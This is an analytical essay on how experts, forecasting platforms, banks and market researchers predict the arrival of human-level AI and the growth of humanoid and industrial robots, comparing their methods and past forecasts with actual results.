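AI Impacts also asks two questions about when machines will overtake people completely. High-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, arrives when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The two milestones seem nearly equivalent, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and a machine that is better and cheaper at every task ought to be better and cheaper at every occupation.

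| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation, 10% chance | Full automation, 50% chance | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

AI Impacts randomly chose who answered each question from the same pool of researchers. In 2023, 1,714 answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the one on full automation. Random selection makes it very unlikely that the occupations question happened to reach the pessimists three times in a row, so something about the questions produces the gap.

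Doubts about adoption shouldn't explain the gap between the dates given for all tasks and those given for all occupations. In the two later surveys, both questions tell respondents to consider only feasibility and to ignore work, such as jury service, where being human is the point. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job they think would be among the last to go, so they reach the main question with a job they consider hard to automate in mind. Respondents asked about tasks skip these steps, and only they are told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Grace and colleagues (2025) list these differences but say they do not know which one accounts for the gap.

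Another possible explanation is that people think a job is more than its tasks, because someone has to notice which task needs doing, handle the odd cases and take responsibility for the result. If so, the later date contains real information. I don't think this explains the whole 69-year gap, since noticing what needs doing and handling odd cases are things workers do, and the HLMI definition covers everything workers do. But nobody has run the experiment that would settle it, which would give both groups the same lead-up and change only the one word.

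When respondents in 2023 named a job that would be among the last to be automated, the most popular category was computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences, health care, management and the arts. Construction, cleaning and repair weren't in the top five, so the late date doesn't seem to reflect a belief that manual work will be automated last.

Machines that beat people at every task would have to beat them at physical tasks too. Human-level embodied intelligence is a lower bar than HLMI, because it covers only physical jobs that ordinary people can learn and doesn't require the robot to be cheaper. A consistent respondent should therefore date it no later than HLMI. By this reasoning, the 2023 survey implies at least even odds of such robots by 2047 if one trusts the wording about tasks, or by 2116 if one trusts the wording about occupations. These dates are upper limits inferred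 from the survey, not forecasts that anyone made, and respondents who pictured a chatbot may not have considered physical work such as plumbing.

For individual occupations with a large physical part, the 2016 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at truck driving by 2027, retail work by 2031 and surgery by 2053. Respondents to the later surveys gave later dates for all three.

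### LEAP and its three futures

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to fix several weaknesses of one-off surveys. It questions the same people every month, and they write out their reasons. Many of the questions resolve soon enough for the institute to find out who was right. *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. It also lists 60 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions in scored tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

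Even on this panel, the experts do not share a single view. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

The panel's question on self-driving cars is an example of a well-specified deployment forecast. It gives a place, a date and a quantity, so the answers can be checked in 2031. Autonomous vehicles provided 0.27% of US rideshare trips at the end of 2024. The median expert expected that share to reach 20% by the end of 2030, while the public expected 12% and the superforecasters 8%.

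The question involving household robots is much looser. Panellists read three descriptions of the world at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the slow one, robots in some modern homes can make coffee and load and unload a dishwasher, but they are slower than most people, need a consistent environment and sometimes need human guidance. In advanced factories, autonomous systems do precise, repetitive work that requires little adaptability. The moderate and rapid descriptions go further, and in the rapid one AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer.

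The scenarios describe what robots can do, not how widely they are used, so a few robots in a few homes would be enough to meet them. A capability also has to be cheap, but the rule for this compares only the cost of computation with a human salary, so a robot whose body costs as much as a house could still qualify.

Panellists estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, pick each scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert's estimate was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, which leaves about 49% for the moderate one. Murphy and colleagues originally reported these estimates as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves.

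The share of panellists expected to call progress rapid is different from the probability of rapid progress. Anna, an imaginary panellist, is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. She answers 23%, though she thinks there is no chance of rapid progress. Ben, another imaginary panellist, thinks there is a 20% chance of progress so fast that 95% of the panel will call it rapid, and an 80% chance of progress that only 5% will call rapid. His expected share is 0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 5% = 23%. He gives the same answer as Anna but believes there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, so readers cannot work out what either of them believes from the answer alone.

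A LEAP author at first defended the method. No official statistic can settle a question about 2030 that depends on judgement, and letting a future panel decide gives forecasters something they can be scored on. That is a fair reason to ask the question this way, but not to report the answers as probabilities. By early December 2025 the institute had changed the wording in both the paper and the announcement. Under the corrected wording, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the state of AI most closely matches the rapid scenario.

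Critics had a second complaint, which the correction doesn't address. Panellists had to choose one of the three scenarios, and even the slow one includes a good deal of progress. At the time, forecasters on the website Metaculus did not expect robots that could do various household chores until mid-2032, so in the slow scenario these robots arrived earlier than a fairly optimistic crowd expected. The word "slow" might also lead people to think that this much progress is the least they could expect. The LEAP author replied that "best match" covers worlds that fall short of the slow scenario, that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened, and that adding more scenarios would tire people out.

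The critics seem right about robots in particular, because each scenario bundles robots with novels, songs, customer service and software. Someone who expects superb software and useless robots has to pick the scenario that fits best overall, and will probably base that choice on the software. So the 28% for the slow scenario can't be read as a forecast of whether dishwasher-loading robots will exist by 2030.

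LEAP's views on robots are in a separate wave of questions it has since devoted to robotics. The date that people quote comes from a later wave, held in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median year for artificial general intelligence of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The definition covers AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every *primarily non-physical* occupation, so it could be met even if no robot could make a bed.

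Panellists first gave the chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such AI exists, and the median was 80%. Assuming this would happen, they then gave a year for it, and the median was 2050. Together, the two medians imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), rather than even odds.

### A $20,000 robot that learns from video

Metaculus lets anyone forecast and publishes a running community estimate. In its question *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot…*, forecasters estimate the chance that such a robot, able to learn new tasks from video, will be on sale for less than $20,000. In July 2026, 112 forecasters put the chance at 74%. A robot could meet every condition in the headline and still be useless in a home, so the estimate should not be read as a forecast of affordable domestic help.

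A hypothetical waist-high humanoid that costs $6,000, sells mostly to universities and can't lift a saucepan would still fit the headline. After its software processes video clips of people stacking cups, waving and pressing buttons, the robot copies these actions, succeeding six times in ten. It is on sale, cheap, able to learn from video and not limited to one job. The headline has no condition on strength, speed, reliability or safety around children, and a single model on sale would be enough.

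The requirement that a robot cost less than $20,000 is just as arbitrary. It would exclude a $25,000 machine that did all the housework unattended. It would also exclude NEO at its launch price of exactly $20,000. Renting NEO at $499 a month costs $19,960 over forty months, and someone would have to decide whether that counts.

Forecasters on the site have noticed some of this. They list the low prices of existing humanoids and "resolution criteria uncertainties" among the reasons for a higher probability, which suggests that some of them expect a generous ruling. The main reason they give for a lower probability is that robots still need teleoperation to learn complex tasks. Part of the 74% therefore reflects how forecasters expect the rules to be applied, so the figure is not an estimate of the chance of a useful household robot by 2030.

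A question about usefulness would describe a test and leave out the video, since the owner doesn't care how the robot learned. For example, an independent tester might put a robot that anyone can buy into twenty homes it has never seen and record whether, with nobody steering it, it clears the table and loads the dishwasher on nine evenings out of ten. A forecast for this question would surely be well below 74%.

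### Forecasts for manual jobs

Metaculus forecasters also approach the subject through employment. In *Laborers and Movers*, they estimate how the number of Americans in those jobs will change from its 2025 level by 2027, 2030 and 2035. A companion question, *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers…*, lists humanoid robots not being ready as a reason to expect more of these jobs in 2030, and robots being available to rent as a reason to expect fewer in 2035.

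The professional forecasters' comments could all be right, because they concern different stages of adoption. Nathan Metzger is talking about products on sale, and thinks it nearly inevitable that several companies will be selling competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030. Ľuboš Saloky is talking about the present, and describes today's humanoids as experimental, held back by speed, cost, energy use and poor dexterity. Yann Riviere is talking about wide use, and points out that eliminating 7 million jobs would take a lot of robots.

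IDC's shipment figures illustrate Riviere's point. Filling 7 million jobs with one robot each would take almost 390 times the number of humanoids IDC counted as shipped worldwide in 2025. If each robot worked around the clock and replaced three people, it would still take about 130 times that number. Warehouses can automate with cheaper machines than humanoids, so these figures don't set a limit on job losses, but they show that a competent robot on the market in 2029 would be far from replacing all loading-dock workers in 2030.

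Employment figures are a poor measure of robot use, although they have the advantage that the government publishes them and nobody has to judge what "general-purpose" means. A recession would reduce the number of employed movers without any robots, and a boom in online shopping could increase it even as robots spread. American employment would also fall if workers abroad steered the robots remotely.

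## How banks and market researchers project robot numbers

Banks and market researchers forecast quantities, such as 1.4 million humanoids a year by 2035 or a billion in use by 2050, whereas surveys mostly produce dates. A reader can check most steps of the usual method with a calculator. Analysts start with the jobs robots might do and guess what share of those jobs robots will take. They then compare a robot's price with the wages it would save, assume the price will fall, and draw a curve from today's sales up to the result.

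### From jobs to robots

Goldman Sachs explains its method in more detail than most other forecasters. In *Humanoid Robot*, Du and Isayama (2024) quadrupled the bank's forecast for 2035, to 1.4 million humanoids a year. To test whether there would be demand for that many, they calculated how many robots it would take to replace 5%, 10% or 15% of the world's workers in car manufacturing and four kinds of dangerous work.

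| Work | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 15% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal mining | 514,000 | 1,029,000 | 1,543,000 |
| Car manufacturing | 434,000 | 867,000 | 1,301,000 |
| Hazardous chemicals | 98,000 | 198,000 | 296,000 |
| Disaster rescue | 89,000 | 178,000 | 269,000 |
| Nuclear reactor maintenance | 11,000 | 21,000 | 31,000 |
| Total | 1.1 million | 2.3 million | 3.4 million |

Almost half of these robots would work in coal mines, where humanoids have not been deployed so far. The percentages are assumptions, and the result is proportional to them, so assuming 1% instead of 10% would reduce the total from 2.3 million robots to about 230,000. Du and Isayama included homes and eldercare only in a more optimistic scenario, because they thought it was not yet clear whether a general-purpose robot could do that work.

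The table shows the number of robots in use, while the headline forecast is for annual shipments. Du and Isayama assume that a robot lasts five years. If shipments grew by 50% to 70% a year and reached 1.4 million in 2035, between 3.2 and 3.7 million robots would be in use by then, roughly matching the table's 15% column. The headline forecast is therefore near the top of the range they tested.

Morgan Stanley starts from the value of the global labour market, which it puts at $40 trillion a year, based on 4 billion workers earning $10,000 each. Its earlier model for the United States, in *Could AI Robots Help Fill the Labor Gap?*, projects 8 million humanoids at work by 2040 and 63 million by 2050, potentially affecting 75% of occupations. The bank estimates the effect on wages in 2040 at $357 billion, or about $45,000 per robot, so each robot replaces roughly one American salary. The 75%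 figure doesn't show whether there will be 63 million robots or 6 million, because that depends on what they cost and how quickly employers buy them.

### When a robot pays for itself

Suppose a robot costs P to buy and m a year to run. It does s times as much work in a year as a person who earns w. It pays for itself after

P / (s × w − m) years.

A $50,000 robot that costs $5,000 a year to run pays for itself in two years if it does as much work as a worker who earns $30,000 a year. If it does half as much, it takes five years, which is the full working life Goldman assumes for a robot. If it does a tenth as much, it never pays for itself. At twice the worker's output, it takes eleven months.

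Du and Isayama assumed that a robot would produce twice as much as a worker, which it might do by working two full shifts at human speed. They therefore expected factory uses to become economic between 2024 and 2027 and consumer uses between 2028 and 2031. About a year remains of the period they gave for factories. In June, Wang (2026) found in *Humanoid Robot Production Surged Tenfold in 2025, But Commercial Deployments Remain Limited* that the market still had no large, long-running deployments made for purely commercial reasons. Subsidies, strategic investors and partnerships with suppliers drove most projects in 2025.

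Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) projects an operating cost of about $2 an hour for a full-size robot priced at $20,000 to $30,000. A $25,000 robot has to work 12,500 hours before its purchase price alone comes down to $2 an hour. That is more than six years of an ordinary full-time job, or a little over two years at sixteen hours a day. If the robot works at half a person's speed, the work a person does in an hour costs $4.

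### Exponential and S-shaped growth

Once analysts have an idea of eventual demand, they need a path to it. Under exponential growth, sales rise by the same percentage every year. If N₀ is today's sales and g is the growth rate, sales after t years are

N(t) = N₀ × (1 + g)^t.

This can't continue for long, because the number of possible buyers is finite. An S-shaped curve starts out in the same way and then flattens as it approaches a ceiling, K. The best-known version is the logistic curve:

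N(t) = K / [1 + ((K − N₀) / N₀) × (1 + g)^(−t)].

While sales are far below the ceiling, the two formulas give nearly the same numbers. All three paths in the table start from IDC's count of 18,000 humanoids in 2025 and initially grow by 95% a year.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling of 1 million a year | S-curve, ceiling of 100 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 35,100 | 34,500 | 35,100 |
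| 2027 | 68,400 | 65,200 | 68,400 |
| 2028 | 133,000 | 120,000 | 133,000 |
| 2030 | 508,000 | 341,000 | 505,000 |
| 2035 | 14.3 million | 936,000 | 12.5 million |
| 2040 | 403 million | 998,000 | 80 million |

In 2027, the path that levels off at 1 million a year is only 5% below the path that never levels off. That gap is too small to detect when IDC's count for 2025 is almost 40% above Omdia's. By 2035, the two paths differ by a factor of fifteen. Analysts can't work out the ceiling from 2020s sales figures, so they have to base it on something else, usually a view about which jobs robots will be able to do.

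Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) projects more than a billion humanoid robots in use by 2050, about 930 million of them in industry and commerce and 80 million in homes. Adam Jonas, one of the bank's analysts, expects adoption to be fairly slow until the mid-2030s, partly because he thinks a useful household robot needs about another decade of technical progress. The bank expects 13 million in service by 2035, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). Reaching a billion by 2050 would then take growth of about 34% a year.

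### The forecasts side by side

Bank of America expects makers to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, according to Lichtenberg's *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (2026). In April, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecast shipments of more than 510,000 in 2030. By September, IDC had raised that forecast by about half, to over 750,000, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). Berg Insight, a Swedish firm that studies connected devices, expects annual shipments to reach 26 million by 2040, according to AZoRobotics' *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (2026).

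The growth rates below are calculated from the forecasts, starting from IDC's figure of 18,000 shipments in 2025 unless the table gives another starting point.

| Forecaster | Published | What it counts | Forecast | Growth needed each year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | January 2024 | Shipments | 1.4 million in 2035 | 55% | Du and Isayama |
| Morgan Stanley | May 2025 | Robots in use | about 1 billion in 2050 | 34% from 2035 | Morgan Stanley |
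| Omdia | January 2026 | Shipments | 2.6 million in 2035 | 70% from its own 13,000 | Shanghai Government |
| Bank of America | March 2026 | Shipments | 1.2 million in 2030 | 91% from its own 90,000 in 2026 | Lichtenberg |
| IDC | April 2026 | Shipments | over 510,000 in 2030 | 95% | IDC |
| Interact Analysis | June 2026 | Shipments for real-world work | over 700,000 in 2035 | 80% from about 2,000 | Wang |
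| Roland Berger | 2026 | Robots sold | 10 to 30 million in 2035 | 88% to 110% | Roland Berger |
| Berg Insight | September 2026 | Shipments | 26 million in 2040 | 64% from its own 16,000 | AZoRobotics |
| IDC, revised | September 2026 | Shipments | over 750,000 in 2030 | 111% | IT之家 |

Totals over these periods depend heavily on the growth rate. After five years, 18,000 robots become about 508,000 at 95% a year, but about 137,000 at 50%. Reaching Berg's figure for 2040 from IDC's April figure for 2030 would take another ten years of growth at 48% a year, or 43% from IDC's revised figure.

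Two of the published growth rates don't match the start and end figures given with them. Bank of America gives 86% a year, but growth between its two shipment figures works out to 91%. Berg gives 63.7% a year from 16,000 robots in 2026, but that rate is correct only if the 16,000 is the figure for 2025. The year matters because Counterpoint has since counted more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Berg may be counting fewer kinds of robot, though, since its announcement describes an industry of companies building full-size humanoids.

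The highest forecast for 2035 is more than forty times the lowest. Some of the gap comes from definitions, because Interact Analysis leaves out robots for research, entertainment and data collection. But those robots should be a small part of a market of 10 million or more by 2035, so most of the gap must come from disagreement about how much useful work robots will be doing.

Forecasts in dollars are even harder to compare, because they depend on guesses about both the number of robots and their price. Morgan Stanley says in one place that its $5 trillion forecast for 2050 includes supply chains and repairs, and in another that it excludes them. Interesting Engineering infers from Goldman's forecast of $38 billion a year that each robot would sell for between the high five figures and the low six figures, but dividing $38 billion by 1.4 million robots gives about $27,000 each.

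### Morgan Stanley's three forecasts for 2026

Forecasts for 2026 can be checked soon, years before the longer ones. Morgan Stanley first expected China to ship 14,000 humanoids in 2026. It doubled that to 28,000 early in the year (CFi, *中国人形机器人商业化部署提速！*, 2026) and raised it to 50,000 in June (Chen, *China’s robot rush*, 2026). The forecast covers only sales to outside customers, not prototypes or robots that makers keep for themselves (Global Times, *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again*).

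The forecast of 14,000 was too low by the summer, since IDC counted more than 19,000 shipments for China in the first half of the year, according to IT之家. The forecast of 28,000 has almost certainly been exceeded too. Counterpoint's worldwide count had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), and Chinese companies make nearly all of the world's humanoids. If fourth-quarter shipments only match the third quarter's, the world total will be about 54,000, close to the June forecast.

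This is a clear case of robot forecasts proving too cautious within a single year. It doesn't show that banks are generally too cautious about robots, since Bank of America's 90,000 for the same year looks far too high. Wallstreetcn's *Goldman Sachs* (2024) reports that Goldman expected 20,000 shipments in 2025, close to IDC's eventual count and about 50% above Omdia's. These forecasts cover only two years of a very young market, so they are weak evidence of how accurate the same banks' forecasts for 2035 will be.

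Morgan Stanley now expects 446,000 shipments from China in 2030, which would need growth of 73% a year from 50,000 in 2026. Its June revision raised its shipment forecasts, but they can be met with much slower growth than in 2026.

### What the forecasters have to gain

Goldman states in its humanoid report that it does and seeks to do business with companies it covers. Analysts' pay depends partly on the bank's profits, which include investment-banking revenue. In the note that raised the China forecast to 50,000, Morgan Stanley also raised its target price for shares in Leaderdrive, which makes gears for robot joints, from 269 yuan to 464. There is currently a lot of money to be made from optimism about robots. Unitree's shares closed 460% up on their first day of trading, according to TrendForce's *Humanoid Robot Market Bulletin* (2026).

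Market researchers use press releases to advertise the full reports they sell. In its release, Berg also forecasts 50.6 million mobile-network subscriptions for humanoids by 2040, which will interest the telecoms companies that buy its research. Roland Berger advises companies on how to enter the market it describes.

None of this makes a particular number wrong. Morgan Stanley's starting figure of 14,000 is low for a bank that simply wanted to flatter the industry. The incentive to flatter is probably stronger for distant dates, because few people will remember in 2050 who predicted a billion robots.

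### What the 2026 robots were for

Shipment counts are a poor measure of demand for robot labour if most of the robots aren't used for labour. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that more than 60% of humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment and performance or to data production and research. Another 19% went to service work such as guiding visitors, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. With roughly 22,000 robots shipped, that is about 2,900 for factories and 1,100 for warehouses.

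Event companies rent out many of the entertainment robots, including AgiBot's small X2, which is popular in China's rental market for performances. One robot can dance at a hundred events a year, so they may need only enough robots for their busiest weekends. Data-production robots work in centres where people guide them through tasks and record the movements to train robot policies. The buyers, many of them government data centres, are paying for robots that might be useful later. If developers learned to train on ordinary video instead, or if funding ran out, much of this demand would disappear.

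Education and research have been even more important for Unitree. About 70% to 74% of the humanoids it sold in 2025 went to universities and research institutions and about 9% to industry, according to the share prospectus that Interesting Engineering cites.

Industry's share is somewhat larger when measured by revenue. Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* puts manufacturing at 17% of sales revenue in 2025 and logistics at 6%. Factory robots probably cost more than the small models used in stage performances.

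The best evidence for the optimists is that the mix of uses is changing quickly. By IDC's count, research, education, performances and government data centres took 83.8% of shipments in 2025 and 69% in the first half of 2026. Shipments for all other uses therefore rose from about 2,900 robots in all of 2025 to about 7,700 in the first half of 2026. In the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES, most of the growth came from shops, theme parks and public places. That category includes both robots that fetch medicine from pharmacy shelves and robots that wave at children, without counting them separately.

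Even so, the mix of uses is still far from what forecasters expected. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* predicts that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry will take 72% of installations in 2027. In the first half of 2026, manufacturing and logistics together took 18%. Counterpoint also predicts that cumulative installations will pass 100,000 by 2027, which now looks easy to reach. It seems to have underestimated how many robots would sell and overestimated the share that would go to industry.

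Customers with physical work to do may also prefer other robots to humanoids. China's State Grid, which runs most of the country's electricity network, published a 6.8 billion yuan order in 2026 for 500 humanoids (6% of the machines), 3,000 two-armed robots and 5,000 four-legged ones, according to Wallstreetcn's *行业跨入“早期商业化”阶段！* (2026).

### The parts bill and the experience curve

Nearly every forecast relies on robots getting cheaper. Bank of America estimates that the parts for a Chinese-made humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025 and will cost less than $17,000 by 2030. Western companies spend $90,000 to $100,000 on each pilot-stage robot. Du and Isayama found that the cost of a high-specification humanoid had fallen 40% in a year, from about $250,000 to $150,000. They had expected a fall of 15% to 20%.

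Forecasters often describe such falls with an experience curve, on which cost falls by a fixed share every time total output to date doubles. If C₀ is the cost today, L is the share saved per doubling and d is the number of doublings, the future cost is

C = C₀ × (1 − L)^d.

Bank of America estimates that makers shipped 2,500 humanoids in 2024 and 18,000 in 2025, or about 20,500 in total. If annual shipments then grew at a constant percentage rate from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, the cumulative total would reach about 2.4 million, which is 119 times the 2025 total, or 6.9 doublings. If the parts bill fell 10% with each doubling, it would drop from $35,000 to about $16,900 ($35,000 × 0.9^6.9). The bank's cost forecast therefore requires savings of only about 10% per doubling if its sales forecast is right.

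If shipments instead grew by 50% a year from 18,000, total output would reach about 377,000 by the end of 2030. That is only 4.2 doublings, so with the same 10% saving per doubling, the parts would cost about $22,500. The argument is partly circular, since analysts expect low prices to attract buyers and those buyers to bring down prices. This could still happen, but a slow start would delay both the sales and the price cuts.

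The curve also fits some parts better than others. Phone and car makers already buy cameras and batteries in enormous numbers, so a million humanoids would be unlikely to double any manufacturer's output. Most of the savings therefore have to come from parts that few other machines use. Some savings happen only once. Replacing laboratory-grade components with cheaper ones and machining screws more quickly, for example, produced part of the 40% fall that Du and Isayama found.

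Average prices can also fall because people buy smaller robots. IDC values the nearly 25,000 humanoids of early 2026 at a little over $740 million, or about $30,000 each, which is less than Bank of America's figure for the parts cost of one robot in 2025. Smaller robots probably explain the difference, since Morgan Stanley expects half-size models to make up about 70% of China's shipments in 2026. It expects the average price to rise slightly in 2027 and 2028 as buyers move to full-size robots.

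### How fast production could grow

Actuators, the units of motor and gears that move a robot's joints, are the largest parts cost and the most likely bottleneck. Roland Berger expects them to account for $4,000 of the $11,000 in parts for a full-size robot in 2035, and estimates that actuators and other critical parts still need to become 50% to 90% cheaper. It found suppliers hesitant to invest in more capacity. Their hesitation is understandable because Roland Berger expects hardware designs to settle only around 2028 or 2029, and suppliers could lose money on factories built for designs that are later dropped.

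Chinese suppliers are expanding. Leaderdrive could make about 50,000 harmonic reducers (compact, precise gears) a month in early 2026 and plans to reach 100,000 to 120,000 a month by the end of the year, according to Wallstreetcn. A modern humanoid uses 20 to 40 of them, according to Interesting Engineering. Leaderdrive's planned output would be enough for 30,000 to 72,000 robots a year if all of it went into humanoids. The 1.2 million robots Bank of America projects for 2030 would need 24 to 48 million reducers, at least about 17 times Leaderdrive's planned annual output.

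A seventeenfold increase may be possible. Leaderdrive is roughly doubling its capacity this year, and four more doublings would multiply it by sixteen. Other companies also make reducers, and robot designers can switch to other gears. The supply of reducers therefore seems more likely to slow growth than to cap it, though the supply of every other scarce part would have to keep pace.

Some of those parts may be harder to scale up. Tesla and others use planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a strong push or pull. When Du and Isayama wrote, each screw took an hour or more to make on high-precision grinding machines. Chinese screw makers imported almost all of these machines, mainly from Japan and Europe. The machines' manufacturers couldn't quickly produce more, and their governments might restrict exports. Strong motors also need rare-earth magnets. China has about 69%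 of the world's rare-earth mining and 90% of its magnet processing, according to Interesting Engineering, so a Chinese export ban could stop production at a Western robot factory.

Analysts outside the banks disagree about how much this matters. Roland Berger's forecast of at least 10 million robots in 2035 leaves only six or seven years after designs settle to build a supply chain for them. Interact Analysis puts the commercial turning point after 2032, for reasons that concern customers more than factories. Robots would first need to work reliably without help, pay for themselves and satisfy clearer safety rules. Interesting Engineering's own estimate is a market of $25 billion to $45 billion by 2032 to 2035, and only if robots learn to handle objects reliably in factories and similar settings.

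For now, Interact's explanation fits the numbers better. TrendForce projects that Chinese companies will build more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, while Counterpoint expects worldwide shipments of a little over 50,000. The two firms may be counting different machines, and makers keep some robots to collect data. If that doesn't explain the gap, the industry can already build about twice as many humanoids as it can sell.

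## Industrial robots and factory humanoids: forecasts against results

Industrial robots are the best test of robot forecasting because IFR has counted and forecast them for years. IFR's *Executive Summary* (2013) charts yearly shipments back to 1994, and IFR usually publishes a forecast with each new count. Factory humanoids have almost no history, but their makers have given enough numbers and dates for a first comparison of forecasts with results.

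### Fifteen years of installations

In the table below, installation figures up to 2015 come from IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2016 Industrial Robots* (2016), and those for 2016 to 2018 from IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Industrial Robots* (2019). Most of the later figures come from Müller (2024), in *World Robotics 2024*, and Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*. The figures for 2019 and 2020 are sums of IFR's regional totals, so they leave out some robots that IFR couldn't assign to a region.

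| Year | Robots installed | In operation at year end |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 121,000 | about 1.1 million |
| 2011 | 166,000 | – |
| 2012 | 159,000 | – |
| 2013 | 178,000 | – |
| 2014 | 221,000 | about 1.5 million |
| 2015 | 254,000 | 1.6 million |
| 2016 | over 300,000 | 1.8 million |
| 2017 | almost 400,000 | 2.1 million |
| 2018 | 422,000 | 2.4 million |
| 2019 | about 376,000 | 2.7 million |
| 2020 | about 379,000 | 3.0 million |
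| 2021 | 526,000 | 3.5 million |
| 2022 | 553,000 | 3.9 million |
| 2023 | 541,000 | 4.3 million |
| 2024 | 542,000 | 4.7 million |
| 2025 | about 601,000 | 5.0 million |

From 2010 to 2025, yearly installations grew by an average of 11.3%:

(601,000 / 121,000)^(1/15) − 1 = 0.113.

The number of robots in operation grew at almost the same rate. But the average for installations depends heavily on the starting year, because the financial crisis halved sales in 2009. It is 15.5% a year measured from the 60,000 robots installed that year, and 8.4% measured from the 120,000 installed in 2005. Growth has also slowed, from an average of 16.9% a year between 2010 and 2018 to 5.2% since.

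All of the growth since 2018 has been in China, which installed 154,000 robots in 2018 and 354,000 in 2025. Installations in the rest of the world fell 8% over the same period, from about 268,000 to about 247,000. A forecaster using industrial robots as a base rate therefore has to decide whether the next market will look like China, where the government has subsidised robots as part of a national plan, or like the rest of the world.

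Robots are still scarce in most factories. Müller gives an average of 177 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2024, or one for every 56. The true average is probably lower, because the IFR leaves out countries with few robots. Müller thinks that smaller firms often lack the engineers to design a process around a robot, and that the specialist companies that could do it for them are often the bottleneck.

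Installation is expensive too. IFR estimated in 2016 that a complete robot system, with software, accessories and engineering, costs about three times as much as the robot alone. ASME's *Robots Grow in Numbers* puts it at three to four times. A payback period calculated from the robot's price alone can therefore be far too short. Humanoids might avoid some of this cost if they can use workplaces as they are.

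### How IFR's forecasts turned out

IFR's forecasts have tended to follow recent growth. In 2013, after a year in which sales fell 4%, it expected growth of about 6% a year from 2014 to 2016 (*IFR says robotics industry is looking at a bright future*, 2013). A year later, after sales grew 12%, it expected growth of 12% a year (Vision Systems Design, *IFR*, 2014). Sales then rose 24%, and its next forecast was 15% a year (Robohub, *IFR predicts 15% industrial robot growth through 2018*, 2015). In 2018, after a 30% rise, Bauer expected growth of 14% a year and more than 600,000 robots in 2021 (*Foreword*, 2018).

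Some commercial researchers predicted much faster growth. Robohub's *Competing market research reports agree* (2015) lists a forecast from the research firm Tractica that the whole robotics industry would grow from $28.3 billion in 2015 to $151.7 billion in 2020, about 40% a year. Industrial robot installations rose by only about half over those five years.

The table shows the errors in eleven IFR forecasts, with a negative error meaning the forecast was too low. The 2017 forecast appears in Tobe's *22 research reports forecast sustained robotics industry growth* (2017), the 2022 one in an IFR press release (2022), and the 2023 one in Robohub's *World Robotics 2023 report* (2023). Müller published the last two. The 2013 and 2014 forecast numbers are calculated from IFR's growth rate.

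| Forecast made | What it was for | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Installations in 2016 | about 193,000 | over 300,000 | −36% |
| 2014 | Installations in 2017 | about 281,000 | almost 400,000 | −30% |
| 2015 | Installations in 2018 | about 400,000 | 422,000 | −5% |
| 2016 | Installations in 2019 | 414,000 | about 380,000 | +9% |
| 2017 | New robots, 2017 to 2020 | over 1.7 million | about 1.6 million | +7% |
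| 2018 | Installations in 2021 | over 600,000 | 526,000 | +14% |
| 2019 | Installations in 2022 | 584,000 | 553,000 | +6% |
| 2022 | Installations in 2022 | almost 570,000 | 553,000 | +3% |
| 2023 | Installations in 2024 | 600,000 | 542,000 | +11% |
| 2024 | Installations in 2024 | 541,000 | 542,000 | 0% |
| 2025 | Installations in 2025 | 575,000 | about 601,000 | −4% |

Four forecasts were too low, including the two worst, and six were too high. The forecasts were too low until 2015, then too high until 2023. Some of the errors are related, since anyone who failed to foresee the slump of 2019 was likely to get 2020 and 2021 wrong as well. The small errors mean little, because IFR revises its own results. Bauer reported 381,000 sales for 2017, and a year later IFR had raised the figure to almost 400,000.

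A forecast's accuracy can also depend on whether it is judged on a multi-year total or a single year. IFR's *World Robotics Report 2016* forecast more than 1.4 million new robots by 2019, and factories installed about 1.5 million. The total came true even though IFR's number for 2019 alone was too high, because the boom of 2017 and 2018 made up for the 2019 slump.

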